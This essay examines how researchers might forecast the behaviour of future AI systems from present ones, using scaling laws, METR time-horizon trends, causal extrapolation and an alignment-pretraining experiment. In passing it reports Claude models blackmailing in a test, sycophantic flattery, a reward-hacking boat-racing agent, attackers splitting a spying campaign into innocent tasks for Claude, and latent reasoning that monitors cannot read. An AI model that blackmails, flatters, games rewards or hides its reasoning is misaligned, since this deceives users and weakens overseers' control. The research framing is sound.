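Future systems might resemble present ones because they descend from them. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes several ways the behaviour of today's language models could carry over to much more powerful ones, even though companies present their current rules as provisional. OpenAI, for instance, writes its specification of model behaviour for at most three months ahead.

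Present models can pass their attitudes to later ones most directly through training data. Companies have a model solve problems, keep the reasoning that led to correct answers and use it to train later models. This may also pass on the older model's attitudes. In one experiment that Forethought describes, a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions even after researchers had removed every example in which the teacher acted on them. In another, a student picked up the teacher's liking for something, even though the researchers had used AI systems to filter out signs of it. Later models can also learn from what people write online about Claude or ChatGPT, though further training may remove much of this effect.

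The other ways present systems influence future ones involve people. A company's staff have already negotiated the current rules and tested them in billions of conversations, so large changes take a lot of work and are risky. Users get attached to a model's manner, which made it hard for OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o. Developers write programs that assume models will refuse blatantly harmful requests. And if the public comes to expect AI systems to be politically impartial, people will notice when a company drops that standard.

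So future systems are more likely to inherit some traits than others. Forethought thinks that companies can easily train away narrow behaviours that people notice, which fits the disappearance of blackmail from Anthropic's test. Broad attitudes and goals may be much harder to change quickly. Refusal of harmful requests has a good chance of lasting, because so much software relies on it. Flattery may or may not last, since developers can train against it but users may not notice it. Nobody wants to preserve a weakness such as a low score on a puzzle test. Future systems have little to inherit where models have no settled behaviour yet, as when they negotiate with strangers on a user's behalf.

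If ten models agree partly because they were trained on one another's outputs, they amount to fewer than ten separate tests. Their agreement is then weaker evidence about AI systems in general, but stronger evidence about later models trained on their outputs. A forecaster who relies on this inheritance has to know how developers will train the new system, because the inference doesn't cover a system trained without any earlier model's outputs.

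### Departures already under way

Several companies are trying to build systems outside the present population. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes three main directions. World models learn how the physical world works, largely from video, and predict the results of actions. Pure reinforcement learning relies on trial and error without human examples. Neurosymbolic AI combines a language model with explicit rules and concepts. Outside these three directions, the startup Adaption Labs wants to build smaller systems that need less computing power (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*).

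| Company | Approach | Reported funding round |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion |
| World Labs | World models | $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Pure reinforcement learning | over $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million |
| Adaption Labs | Smaller, adaptive models | $50 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Neurosymbolic AI | $13.5 million |

These funding rounds total about $3.4 billion, but the products are far behind language models. Odyssey's chief executive told Transformer that general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to an OpenAI model from 2019. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives May 2028 as the median date for AMI's first public release, and a 15% chance that a world model beats leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

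Funding is also a poor guide to how different a system will be from present ones. A neurosymbolic system still contains a language model. Ineffable Intelligence, by contrast, wants to do without pretraining or human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the publication Transformer that language models pick up roughly normal human values from their training text. A system trained without human text would lack that starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment with pure reinforcement learning, an AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race.

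Pathway, another company looking beyond transformers, is working on models that learn from experience and reason in latent space, meaning in internal numbers instead of words. Lorica (2026) interviews its chief executive in *What Comes After Transformers?*. Such a model might behave much like present ones in conversation but still differ in a way that matters for safety, because monitors could no longer read its reasoning. A model that keeps learning after release could also drift from the version researchers tested.

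The established companies are hedging as well. Transformer reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Departures from current designs may also come faster if AI systems help find them. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of basic advances in pretraining could begin as soon as 2027, and OpenAI says AI already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

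A future system may be built entirely from existing kinds of model. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) points out that a system of many well-behaved models can still behave badly. Its example is a real spying campaign in which attackers split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks, which Claude carried out without seeing the larger purpose. Most findings of agreement come from tests of single models, so a large organisation of such models could fall outside the sample even if researchers had tested every member.

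The leading systems of the next few years will probably be developed from present language models, so forecasters have some reason to treat the next generation like the last. They have much less reason to treat a system like the one Ineffable wants to build the same way.

### Systems alike in named respects

A forecaster can name the respects she thinks matter and treat AI systems as exchangeable only if they are alike in those respects. This is weaker than the assumption that all AI systems form one population.

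Suppose that ten models all flatter, and that developers used human raters to train seven of them but not the other three. If the forecaster thinks that raters matter, she applies Laplace's rule to each group separately. The chance that the next model flatters is then 8/9 if its developers used human raters and 4/5 if they did not. For a group with no tested members, the rule gives one half, which comes from the uniform prior alone. She can raise that figure only by making another linking assumption, that the groups have something in common.

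It matters which respects she uses to group systems, just as it matters which coordinates describe design space. If she uses every respect, each system is in its own group and she can learn nothing about it from past results on other systems, but if she uses too few, she groups systems that behave differently.

Release dates can show that a forecaster has listed too few features to make the systems in a group exchangeable. If the systems are exchangeable, their release dates should not help to predict their behaviour. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides a test of this kind for ability, using reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models whose base models were equally good, as measured by perplexity, scores on a general index of capability still rose over time, about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to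 75%). Matching the models on perplexity alone was therefore not enough to make them exchangeable. A likely reason is that developers had improved post-training, so the forecaster would need to add post-training to her list and test again.

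## Extending trends to larger scale

A forecaster who doubts that the next system belongs in the same group as the last ten can instead assume that the property being forecast changes with scale in a regular way. This linking assumption allows that larger systems may behave differently from smaller ones.

A forecaster can extend a trend to larger scale by making one of three assumptions. The simplest is that the property stays the same at every size. For example, the component that Trott tracked in Pythia emerged at about the same point in training at every size. A more cautious assumption is only that the property changes by no more than a known amount each time scale grows tenfold. A more ambitious one is that the property follows a particular formula, which lets the forecaster calculate a value for a system that hasn't been built.

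### A guaranteed minimum

Suppose every tested model shows some behaviour in 90% of trials, and the rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A system with a thousand times the compute of the largest tested model is three tenfold steps away, so it must show the behaviour in at least 60% of trials. In general, let *r₀* be the rate in the largest tested model, *k* the greatest possible fall per tenfold increase, and *m* the number of times more compute the new system uses:

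rate ≥ *r₀* − *k* × log₁₀(*m*)

The guarantee weakens with every step, falling to 50% after four steps and zero after nine. It also depends heavily on *k*. If the rate could fall by 30 points per step instead of 10, a thousandfold increase in compute could eliminate the behaviour. Testing more models of the same sizes helps to estimate *r₀* more precisely, but it can't show how fast the rate might fall at larger sizes.

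Past changes in the rate show the smallest value *k* can have, but a forecaster needs to know the largest. In the made-up flattery example, the rate fell by at most 5 points per step, to 55%, over the three smaller models. A forecaster who set *k* at 5 on that basis would have guaranteed a rate of at least 50% for the largest model, but its rate was 30%.

A better argument for a bound is that the behaviour has many separate parts. Suppose the rate is an average over 100 equally common kinds of situation, and the behaviour disappears from each kind at a different model size. If it disappears from no more than ten kinds in any tenfold increase in size, the average can fall by no more than 10 percentage points. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) offers some evidence that averages are steadier than their parts: scores averaged over many tasks follow smooth curves as models grow, while scores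 on single tasks may improve, level off or get worse.

But averaging helps only if the changes come at different model sizes. If the behaviour has one cause in all 100 situations, and larger models lack that cause, it can disappear from all of them at once. Anyone who defends a bound therefore needs to know something about what produces the behaviour. The bound also covers only changes in compute, so it would not have applied when blackmail disappeared from Anthropic's test after a change in the kind of training.

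### Forecasting a model's loss

The version that uses a formula has had one great success, which is predicting a model's loss. Loss measures how badly a network predicts text, and the log-perplexity that OpenAI tracks is one form of it. Researchers have found that loss usually falls with scale according to a simple formula, called a scaling law. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), by OpenAI, uses this one:

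*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *C* is the compute used in training and *L*(*C*) is the final loss. The constant *c* is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute developers use, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term, *aC*ᵇ, shrinks as *C* grows because the exponent *b* is negative, and *a* sets its overall size.

Suppose *a* and *c* are both 1, *b* is −0.1, and the smallest training run uses one unit of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. The loss falls from 2.00 to 1.79, then to 1.63 and 1.50. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less.

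OpenAI fitted its formula to smaller models trained by the same method as GPT-4, with as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the formula to forecast the model's final loss, without using any partial results. The forecast closely matched the actual loss, which was measured on OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

The conditions of the test also favoured an accurate prediction, because OpenAI had built its training system to behave predictably as models grew and kept the method the same throughout. The report shows the match between prediction and result in a graph but gives no figure for the error. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's architecture, data and training method, so outsiders cannot check how similar the smaller runs were to GPT-4's.

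An error in the fitted formula changes the loss forecast fairly little, because the curve flattens as it approaches the irreducible part. In the example, a formula with an irreducible loss of 1.2 instead of 1 can fit the first two losses, 2.00 and 1.79, equally well. At 10,000 times the original compute, the two formulas' predictions still differ by only about 3%. But a difference of that size may matter for what a model can do. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear as log-perplexity falls from 0.70 to 0.68, which is also a drop of about 3%.

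### Where the laws hold

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) counts scaling laws among the few predictive frameworks in deep learning that work far beyond the cases used to develop them. Most predictions about neural networks hold only in closely related settings. Nguyen contrasts these predictions with the theory of gravity, which describes both falling objects on Earth and the Moon's orbit.

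Some scaling relations hold across different architectures. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compares models' loss on one body of text with their loss on another, and finds that the relation generally follows a power law with a constant added. This was true of both transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a related result, that models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss have about the same abilities. This held across different scales, architectures and even ways of splitting text into tokens.

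This result is useful to a forecaster who expects a new architecture and the same data, but much less useful to one who expects developers to switch to a different kind of data. To learn this, researchers had to train models with another architecture and compare them, because extending a trend across more transformers could not have shown it.

### From loss to behaviour

Even a perfect forecast of loss may be of little use in predicting how a model will behave. Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, most of them unrelated to any one behaviour. A model could flatter users twice as often with hardly any change in its loss on ordinary text. Two models with the same pretraining loss can also flatter at very different rates after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

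OpenAI tried to predict ability as well as loss, using a set of programming problems called HumanEval. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company recorded forecasts of how often the model would solve them, again by extending a power law from smaller models. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

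To fit the formula, OpenAI used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts, because very low success rates are hard or impossible to estimate. The method therefore can't forecast abilities that the smaller models lack completely, which are the ones that somebody worried about a dangerous new model would most like to forecast.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did well. Extending the trend in the small models' scores would not have predicted the improvement. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness often comes from how the tasks are scored.

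For example, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95% as models grow, and errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. Counting only fully correct answers would make the ability seem to appear suddenly, while giving partial credit would show steady improvement.

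Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a score can jump suddenly without a sudden change inside the model. But their explanation doesn't make all-or-nothing results easy to forecast, and these are often the results people care about. If breaking into a computer takes ten steps, an attacker who gets nine of them right has still failed. A forecaster who expects a 93% chance of success at each step will predict that the whole attack works 48% of the time. If the true chance at each step is 97%, it works 74% of the time. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, later studies have found that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity.

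*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies another problem with multiple-choice tests. A model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the wrong answers as well as to the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 35%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 25% to 40%. The larger model now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did.

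Recent tests suggest that forecasts of performance on particular tasks are still unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores relate to pretraining loss. Only 39% of cases closely fitted the straight line that such forecasts usually assume between loss and rescaled scores. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also change the trend completely.

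Scores that fit a straight line poorly can still follow a pattern. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a neural network that forecasts task scores from the loss on individual tokens instead of the average loss. Its average error over 66 tasks was about 2%, 44% lower than that of a widely used formula. Some of the apparent unpredictability may therefore come from the information lost in averaging. But these tests concern accuracy, and a method that predicts exam scores well may do badly with flattery or blackmail, which depend more on later training. Even for accuracy, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists the reversal on hindsight neglect as still hard to predict.

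### One trend, several forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a trend over time instead of over compute. The best-known trend comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they thought growth might have sped up in 2024.

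In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated the estimates with more tasks. It gave Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on its list, a time horizon of 320 minutes. The table shows what the best model's time horizon would be a year later if it kept growing at the rate METR found for each period.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Forecast one year after 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|
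| since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The last forecast is nearly five times the first, although both start from the same model and assume steady exponential growth. The longer period includes more models, but some were built by methods that developers no longer use. The recent period is more relevant if whatever sped up progress in 2024 will continue, but misleading if it was temporary. A forecaster needs evidence beyond the trend line to decide which is more likely.

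The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two trends measure slightly different things.

METR later found a mistake in its method, which fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. One term in the calculation had made the curves too shallow. According to METR's (2026) post on its modelling assumptions, the correction of 3 March cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. The 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 came before this correction. If the full 20% applied to it, all three forecasts would fall by a fifth, to between 15 and 74 hours, which is a much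 smaller difference than the choice of period makes.

Single estimates remain uncertain even after the correction. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success would lower the estimate to 9 hours, even though it would raise the model's score on those tasks. This is because occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and move its halfway point towards longer tasks. Using only the tasks that METR has kept private gives about 7 hours. In a January 2026 METR post, one of the original study's main authors warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

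The growth rate is less sensitive to some of these choices. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time, and the published data are not enough to check this.

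Some doublings of the time horizon may be easier than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easy stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon under 4 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a horizon of 60 minutes, so it may explain some of the fast growth since 2024. It can't explain all of it, because the horizon still doubled about every 100 days between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6, which came less than a year later.

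These trends are hard to use for forecasting. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster at METR, explains that in January her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In February, METR already estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra expected a figure above 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

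Nobody could do so reliably with METR's existing tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and all three forecasts in the table are above that. METR says there that it didn't fit a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Small differences in the data could therefore put its ceiling almost anywhere. This is a sensible reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it also means that the data so far cannot show whether one is near. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

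The trend may also not carry over to other kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that models do worse on messier ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is far below what a 12-hour horizon would suggest, though the models and the tasks were different. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extending METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. His case is good for what AI can do now but weaker for where it is heading, since the success rate on these tasks doubled in seven months.

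### A pattern that changed at larger sizes

A trend can also reverse even when the method stays the same. For decades, statisticians taught that as a learning method becomes more flexible, its error on new data first falls and then rises, because a method with too few adjustable numbers misses real patterns and one with too many memorises chance details of the training data. This rule seemed to hold for many kinds of method and, as Nguyen notes, it suggests that larger, more complex models should do worse on new data than simpler ones.

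*Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* (Belkin et al., 2019) reports that as models grow, their error on new data peaks near the point where they can fit every training example exactly, then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues called this double descent and found it in neural networks and some methods based on decision trees.

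Fitting a curve to ten points roughly illustrates why this happens. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can usually pass through all ten points in only one way, and it may swing wildly between them. With a thousand, many curves pass through the same points, and a method that tends to produce gentle curves can find one among them.

The older rule held fairly well at the sizes researchers usually studied, but they were wrong to extend it to larger ones. The rule looked general because different kinds of method agreed on it, but they agreed only at sizes too small to show the second fall in error. Anyone who fitted a formula to the rising part of the curve would have predicted that error would keep growing, and adding more small models would have made that wrong prediction look more certain.

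This case shows that a pattern found across many methods is weak evidence for a limit on what happens at larger sizes, unless someone also knows why the pattern holds. One famous case does not show how often such changes happen, and this one turned out well for developers.

### Trends across a change of method

A scaling law is even less useful for a method that no earlier model used, such as the hypothetical X. To apply the old formula, a forecaster has to assume either that X doesn't change *a*, *b* and *c*, or that she knows how it changes them.

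METR's trend has continued through several changes of method, including the growth of reinforcement learning. This gives some reason to expect that ability will keep rising when methods change again. But the trend has continued partly because developers want ability, so they keep the new methods that increase it and drop the ones that don't.

The speed of AI progress can also change when developers change how they work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of it to AI systems helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check that explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that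 METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

A method that makes models more capable might also greatly increase flattery or remove it. Developers could adopt the method either way, because they do not choose methods to keep the rate of flattery changing steadily. A well-tested trend in such a property can at best support forecasts about larger systems built by the same method. By itself, the trend gives no information about a system built by a new method, so a forecaster would need to know what causes present models to flatter users and whether the new method keeps that cause.

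## Shared causes that future systems may keep or lose

The third linking assumption is that present models agree because of a common cause, and that future systems will share that cause. This assumption can support forecasts about systems very different from those sampled, because it doesn't require future systems to resemble present ones in any other way.

Suppose models flatter because human raters reward it. A system with a new architecture and a hundred times the compute will probably flatter too, as long as its developers use the same sort of raters. A near copy of a present model may not, if its developers have replaced the raters with a program that checks whether answers are true. A forecaster who judged by how closely each system's design resembled that of present models would predict the opposite in both cases.

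To use this assumption, a forecaster has to show that the suspected cause produces the property in present models, and that it will be present and have the same effect in the future system. Agreement helps little with either task, because ten models that flatter users have many features in common, and any of those features could be the cause.

### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel studied this kind of inference in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. Many of his examples concern researchers who test a substance on animals because testing it on people would be unethical.

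One approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is reason to think it won't. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, since someone who knows nothing about two systems knows of no differences between them. Under this rule, any finding about present models would carry over to a system that nobody has designed yet.

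Checking that the same mechanism operates in animals and people seems better, but it can make the animal study unnecessary. A researcher who had traced the whole mechanism in people would already know whether the substance harms them. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

His solution is comparative process tracing, which *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains in two steps. Researchers first trace the mechanism in the animal by looking for the distinctive marks that each stage should leave. They then compare the animal with people only at stages where a difference is likely and would affect the result. The most useful stages to compare are close to the outcome, at points that every effect of the cause has to pass through. If a cause works through stages B, C and D in turn, and any important difference at B or C would also show up at D, then comparing D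 is enough.

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats, but studies had not found the same in mice. People who had consumed aflatoxins had more liver cancer than others, but many also had hepatitis B, a major cause of liver cancer. So researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second stage mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In laboratory tests, the amount of poison that attached to DNA in human cells was also closer to the amount in rat cells than in mouse cells. The researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, even though rats are much more like mice than like people.

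Khosrowi doubts that the method works as well for forecasts. In the aflatoxin case, people had already consumed the poison and some had cancer, so researchers only had to work out whether the poison had caused the cancer. Someone predicting how a new policy will work in a particular place has seen neither the policy nor its effects there, and the stages worth comparing may not exist there until the policy begins.

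An AI system that nobody has built is an extreme case of this, but its developers can often inspect some stages before they finish it. Raters usually influence a model through a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict which answers raters prefer and then scores the main model's answers during training. If raters cause flattery, their influence has to pass through those scores. Developers could therefore check whether the new reward model gives higher scores to agreeable answers, without knowing who the raters were or what instructions they had. A reassuring result would rule out only this route, because the system could still learn to flatter from its training text or another reward.

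### A formula for moving a result

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when researchers can apply the result of an experiment in one population to another population where they cannot run the experiment. In their simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. The formula is:

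P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_*z* P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P\*(*z*)

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome and *z* is the age group. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P\* for probabilities in New York. do(*x*) means that somebody gives people the treatment, as in a trial, instead of observing those who choose it. The sign Σ_*z* means that we add up the results for all age groups. So the formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

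Suppose the treatment cures 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. If younger people make up 70% of Los Angeles, the overall cure rate there is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 68%. If they make up only 40% of New York, the forecast cure rate there is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 56%.

To use the formula, researchers need to know the mix of age groups in New York, which they can look up. They also need to know that the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age. They can't look that up, and testing it directly would mean running the trial in New York, which brings back the extrapolator's circle. The trial must also have included every age group found in New York. Suppose a third city is 20% children, whom the trial excluded, 30% younger adults and 50% older adults. The adults contribute 44 percentage points to the cure rate and the children could contribute anything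 from 0 to 20, so researchers can conclude only that the rate lies between 44% and 64%.

The choice of groups also requires causal knowledge. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and that skills have no effect on the treatment but tend to vary with age. If New Yorkers have different skills only because they learn languages younger, the researchers should use the Los Angeles result unchanged. If the difference in skills reflects a difference in age, they may need to adjust the result. The recorded data could be identical in both cases. Benchmark scores could mislead a forecaster about AI systems in the same way, because two systems with equal scores may respond differently to the next stage of training.

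Khosrowi distinguishes three ways populations can differ, and the formula deals with only one, a different mix of groups. The same cause may also have a stronger or weaker effect in the new population, or it may work through a different mechanism or not at all. For example, extra lessons might help pupils at one school but harm them at another, where classmates tease anyone who needs help.

For AI, the formula works best when future systems are a new mixture of familiar kinds. If half of next year's models learn from expert raters and half from ordinary users, and researchers have tested both kinds, they can reweight the old results. A system that learns from a kind of feedback no earlier model received belongs to a group without results, like the children in the third city. Here, though, that group is the whole target population, so the formula allows any answer from 0% to 100%.

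*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) extends this work with a procedure that determines, for any causal diagram, whether a result can be carried over and by what formula. The user has to supply the diagram, including which mechanisms the two populations share. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this takes more knowledge than drawing a diagram of one population. They also observe that researchers would rather "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption attracts criticism. The argument about agreement is a threat in this sense, and a linking assumption would answer it.

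### A drug that seemed safe for the liver

Agreement across species can mislead people when the species lack the relevant mechanism, as happened before the disastrous trial of fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B. According to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, studies in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had found no sign of liver injury at doses up to 1,000 times the human one. *TGN1412*, a paper on another disastrous drug trial, adds woodchucks to the list. It also mentions bone marrow and heart damage in some of the animals, but no sign of liver injury.

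In 1993, researchers began a trial in which 15 patients were to take fialuridine for six months. Peltz and Glenn, in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, report that for the first eight weeks the drug acted strongly against the virus and patients had few side effects. The researchers had to stop the trial by week 13. Seven patients developed liver failure, of whom five died and two needed emergency transplants.

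The probable cause is damage to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy and have some of their own DNA. In the proposed mechanism, described in *An Engineered Protein-Based Building Block (Albumin Methacryloyl)*, a protein called hENT1 carries the drug into human mitochondria, where the drug becomes part of their DNA and stops them from working properly. Rodents lack this transporter in their mitochondria. Peltz and Glenn say only that this may explain the difference, but it does not by itself explain why dogs and monkeys showed no liver injury.

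If this explanation is right, testing another ordinary strain of mouse would not have revealed the danger, because those mice would have lacked the transporter too. Years later, Peltz, Glenn and their colleagues revealed it by changing the suspected part of the animal. They gave fialuridine to mice whose livers contained human cells, and the mice developed liver failure. Laboratory tests supported this result, with human liver cells at least about 20 times as sensitive to the drug as rat liver cells.

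*The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* notes that four earlier trials in people, like the animal tests, had found no toxicity. Those trials were shorter, and in one pilot study, for instance, 43 patients took the drug for two or four weeks. Their results agreed but missed the toxicity, even though they were done in the right species, because none of them treated patients for long enough. Tests of AI systems could have the same weakness if they last an hour and the systems then work for months.

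One famous failure shows that results from five species can be very little evidence about a sixth if all five happen to lack something the sixth has. A single case cannot show how often animal tests mislead people.

### What present models have in common

Present language models share at least four features that could be common causes of their behaviour: training on human-written text, next-token prediction, gradient descent and similar preference training.

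Nearly all present AI systems learn from large amounts of human-written text. Developers vary the language, quality and subject of that text, so researchers can compare models trained on different material, but they have hardly any capable models trained without human writing. The next generation of language models will almost certainly still learn from human writing, though more of their training text will come from earlier models, which is one way that traits pass between generations. A system like the one Ineffable Intelligence wants to build would not learn from human writing.

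Present language models also share a pretraining objective, predicting the next token. Comparing transformers with other architectures doesn't show whether this objective causes a property they share, because both are usually trained with it. Its effects are also hard to separate from those of human-written text, because nearly all present models learn by predicting such text. A property they all share could come from the text, the objective, or the combination. Future language models will probably keep next-token prediction as a first stage of training, but later stages with other objectives may affect their behavior more.

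Gradient descent is the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks. It calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the network's error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. It is the most likely of the four causes to survive, because world models and pure reinforcement learning normally depend on it too. But it barely varies among present models, and it explains little by itself, since it also trains networks that recognise handwritten digits and don't produce flattery.

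Preference training, in which developers reward the answers that people or other AI systems prefer, is much easier to test. Researchers can compare a model before and after this training, or change who gives the ratings. Future systems are also most likely to lose this cause, since developers constantly revise this stage. For example, Anthropic's Claude models stopped blackmailing in the company's own test after it changed the training that follows pretraining.

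The causes most likely to last are so general that they explain few specific behaviours, and they are hard to test because nearly all present models share them. Developers can easily remove a cause specific enough to explain flattery, whether or not they mean to. A property can also have more than one sufficient cause. If raters and training text can each make a model flatter its users, a system trained without raters may still do so.

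### Changing what a model reads about AI

Researchers can narrow down a broad cause, such as human-written text, by changing one part of it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the text about AI. Human-written text about AI includes many stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from them that AIs behave this way.

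Researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of terms to find and replace documents that discussed AI or showed intelligent machines in a bad light, which removed about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that misbehave, and the other's described AI systems that face the same temptations and behave well.

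The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations. For each one, the model chose between an aligned and a misaligned answer. They had written synthetic documents to match some of the questions but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before any post-training.

| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
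|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, and it extended to situations the added documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Removing most text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but adding bad examples raised it only slightly, and not at all on the questions without matching documents. A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% does not show a preference for misaligned answers.

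The differences shrank after post-training but did not disappear. When Tice and colleagues also gave the models a prompt meant to encourage good behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, and the one trained on ordinary text 34%. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to discourage it.

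This tests a cause much better than comparing commercial models, which differ in many ways at once. Its main limits are that the models were small, that there was only one of each kind, and that choosing between two written answers is very different from acting. The models' post-training also left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning that leading developers now use.

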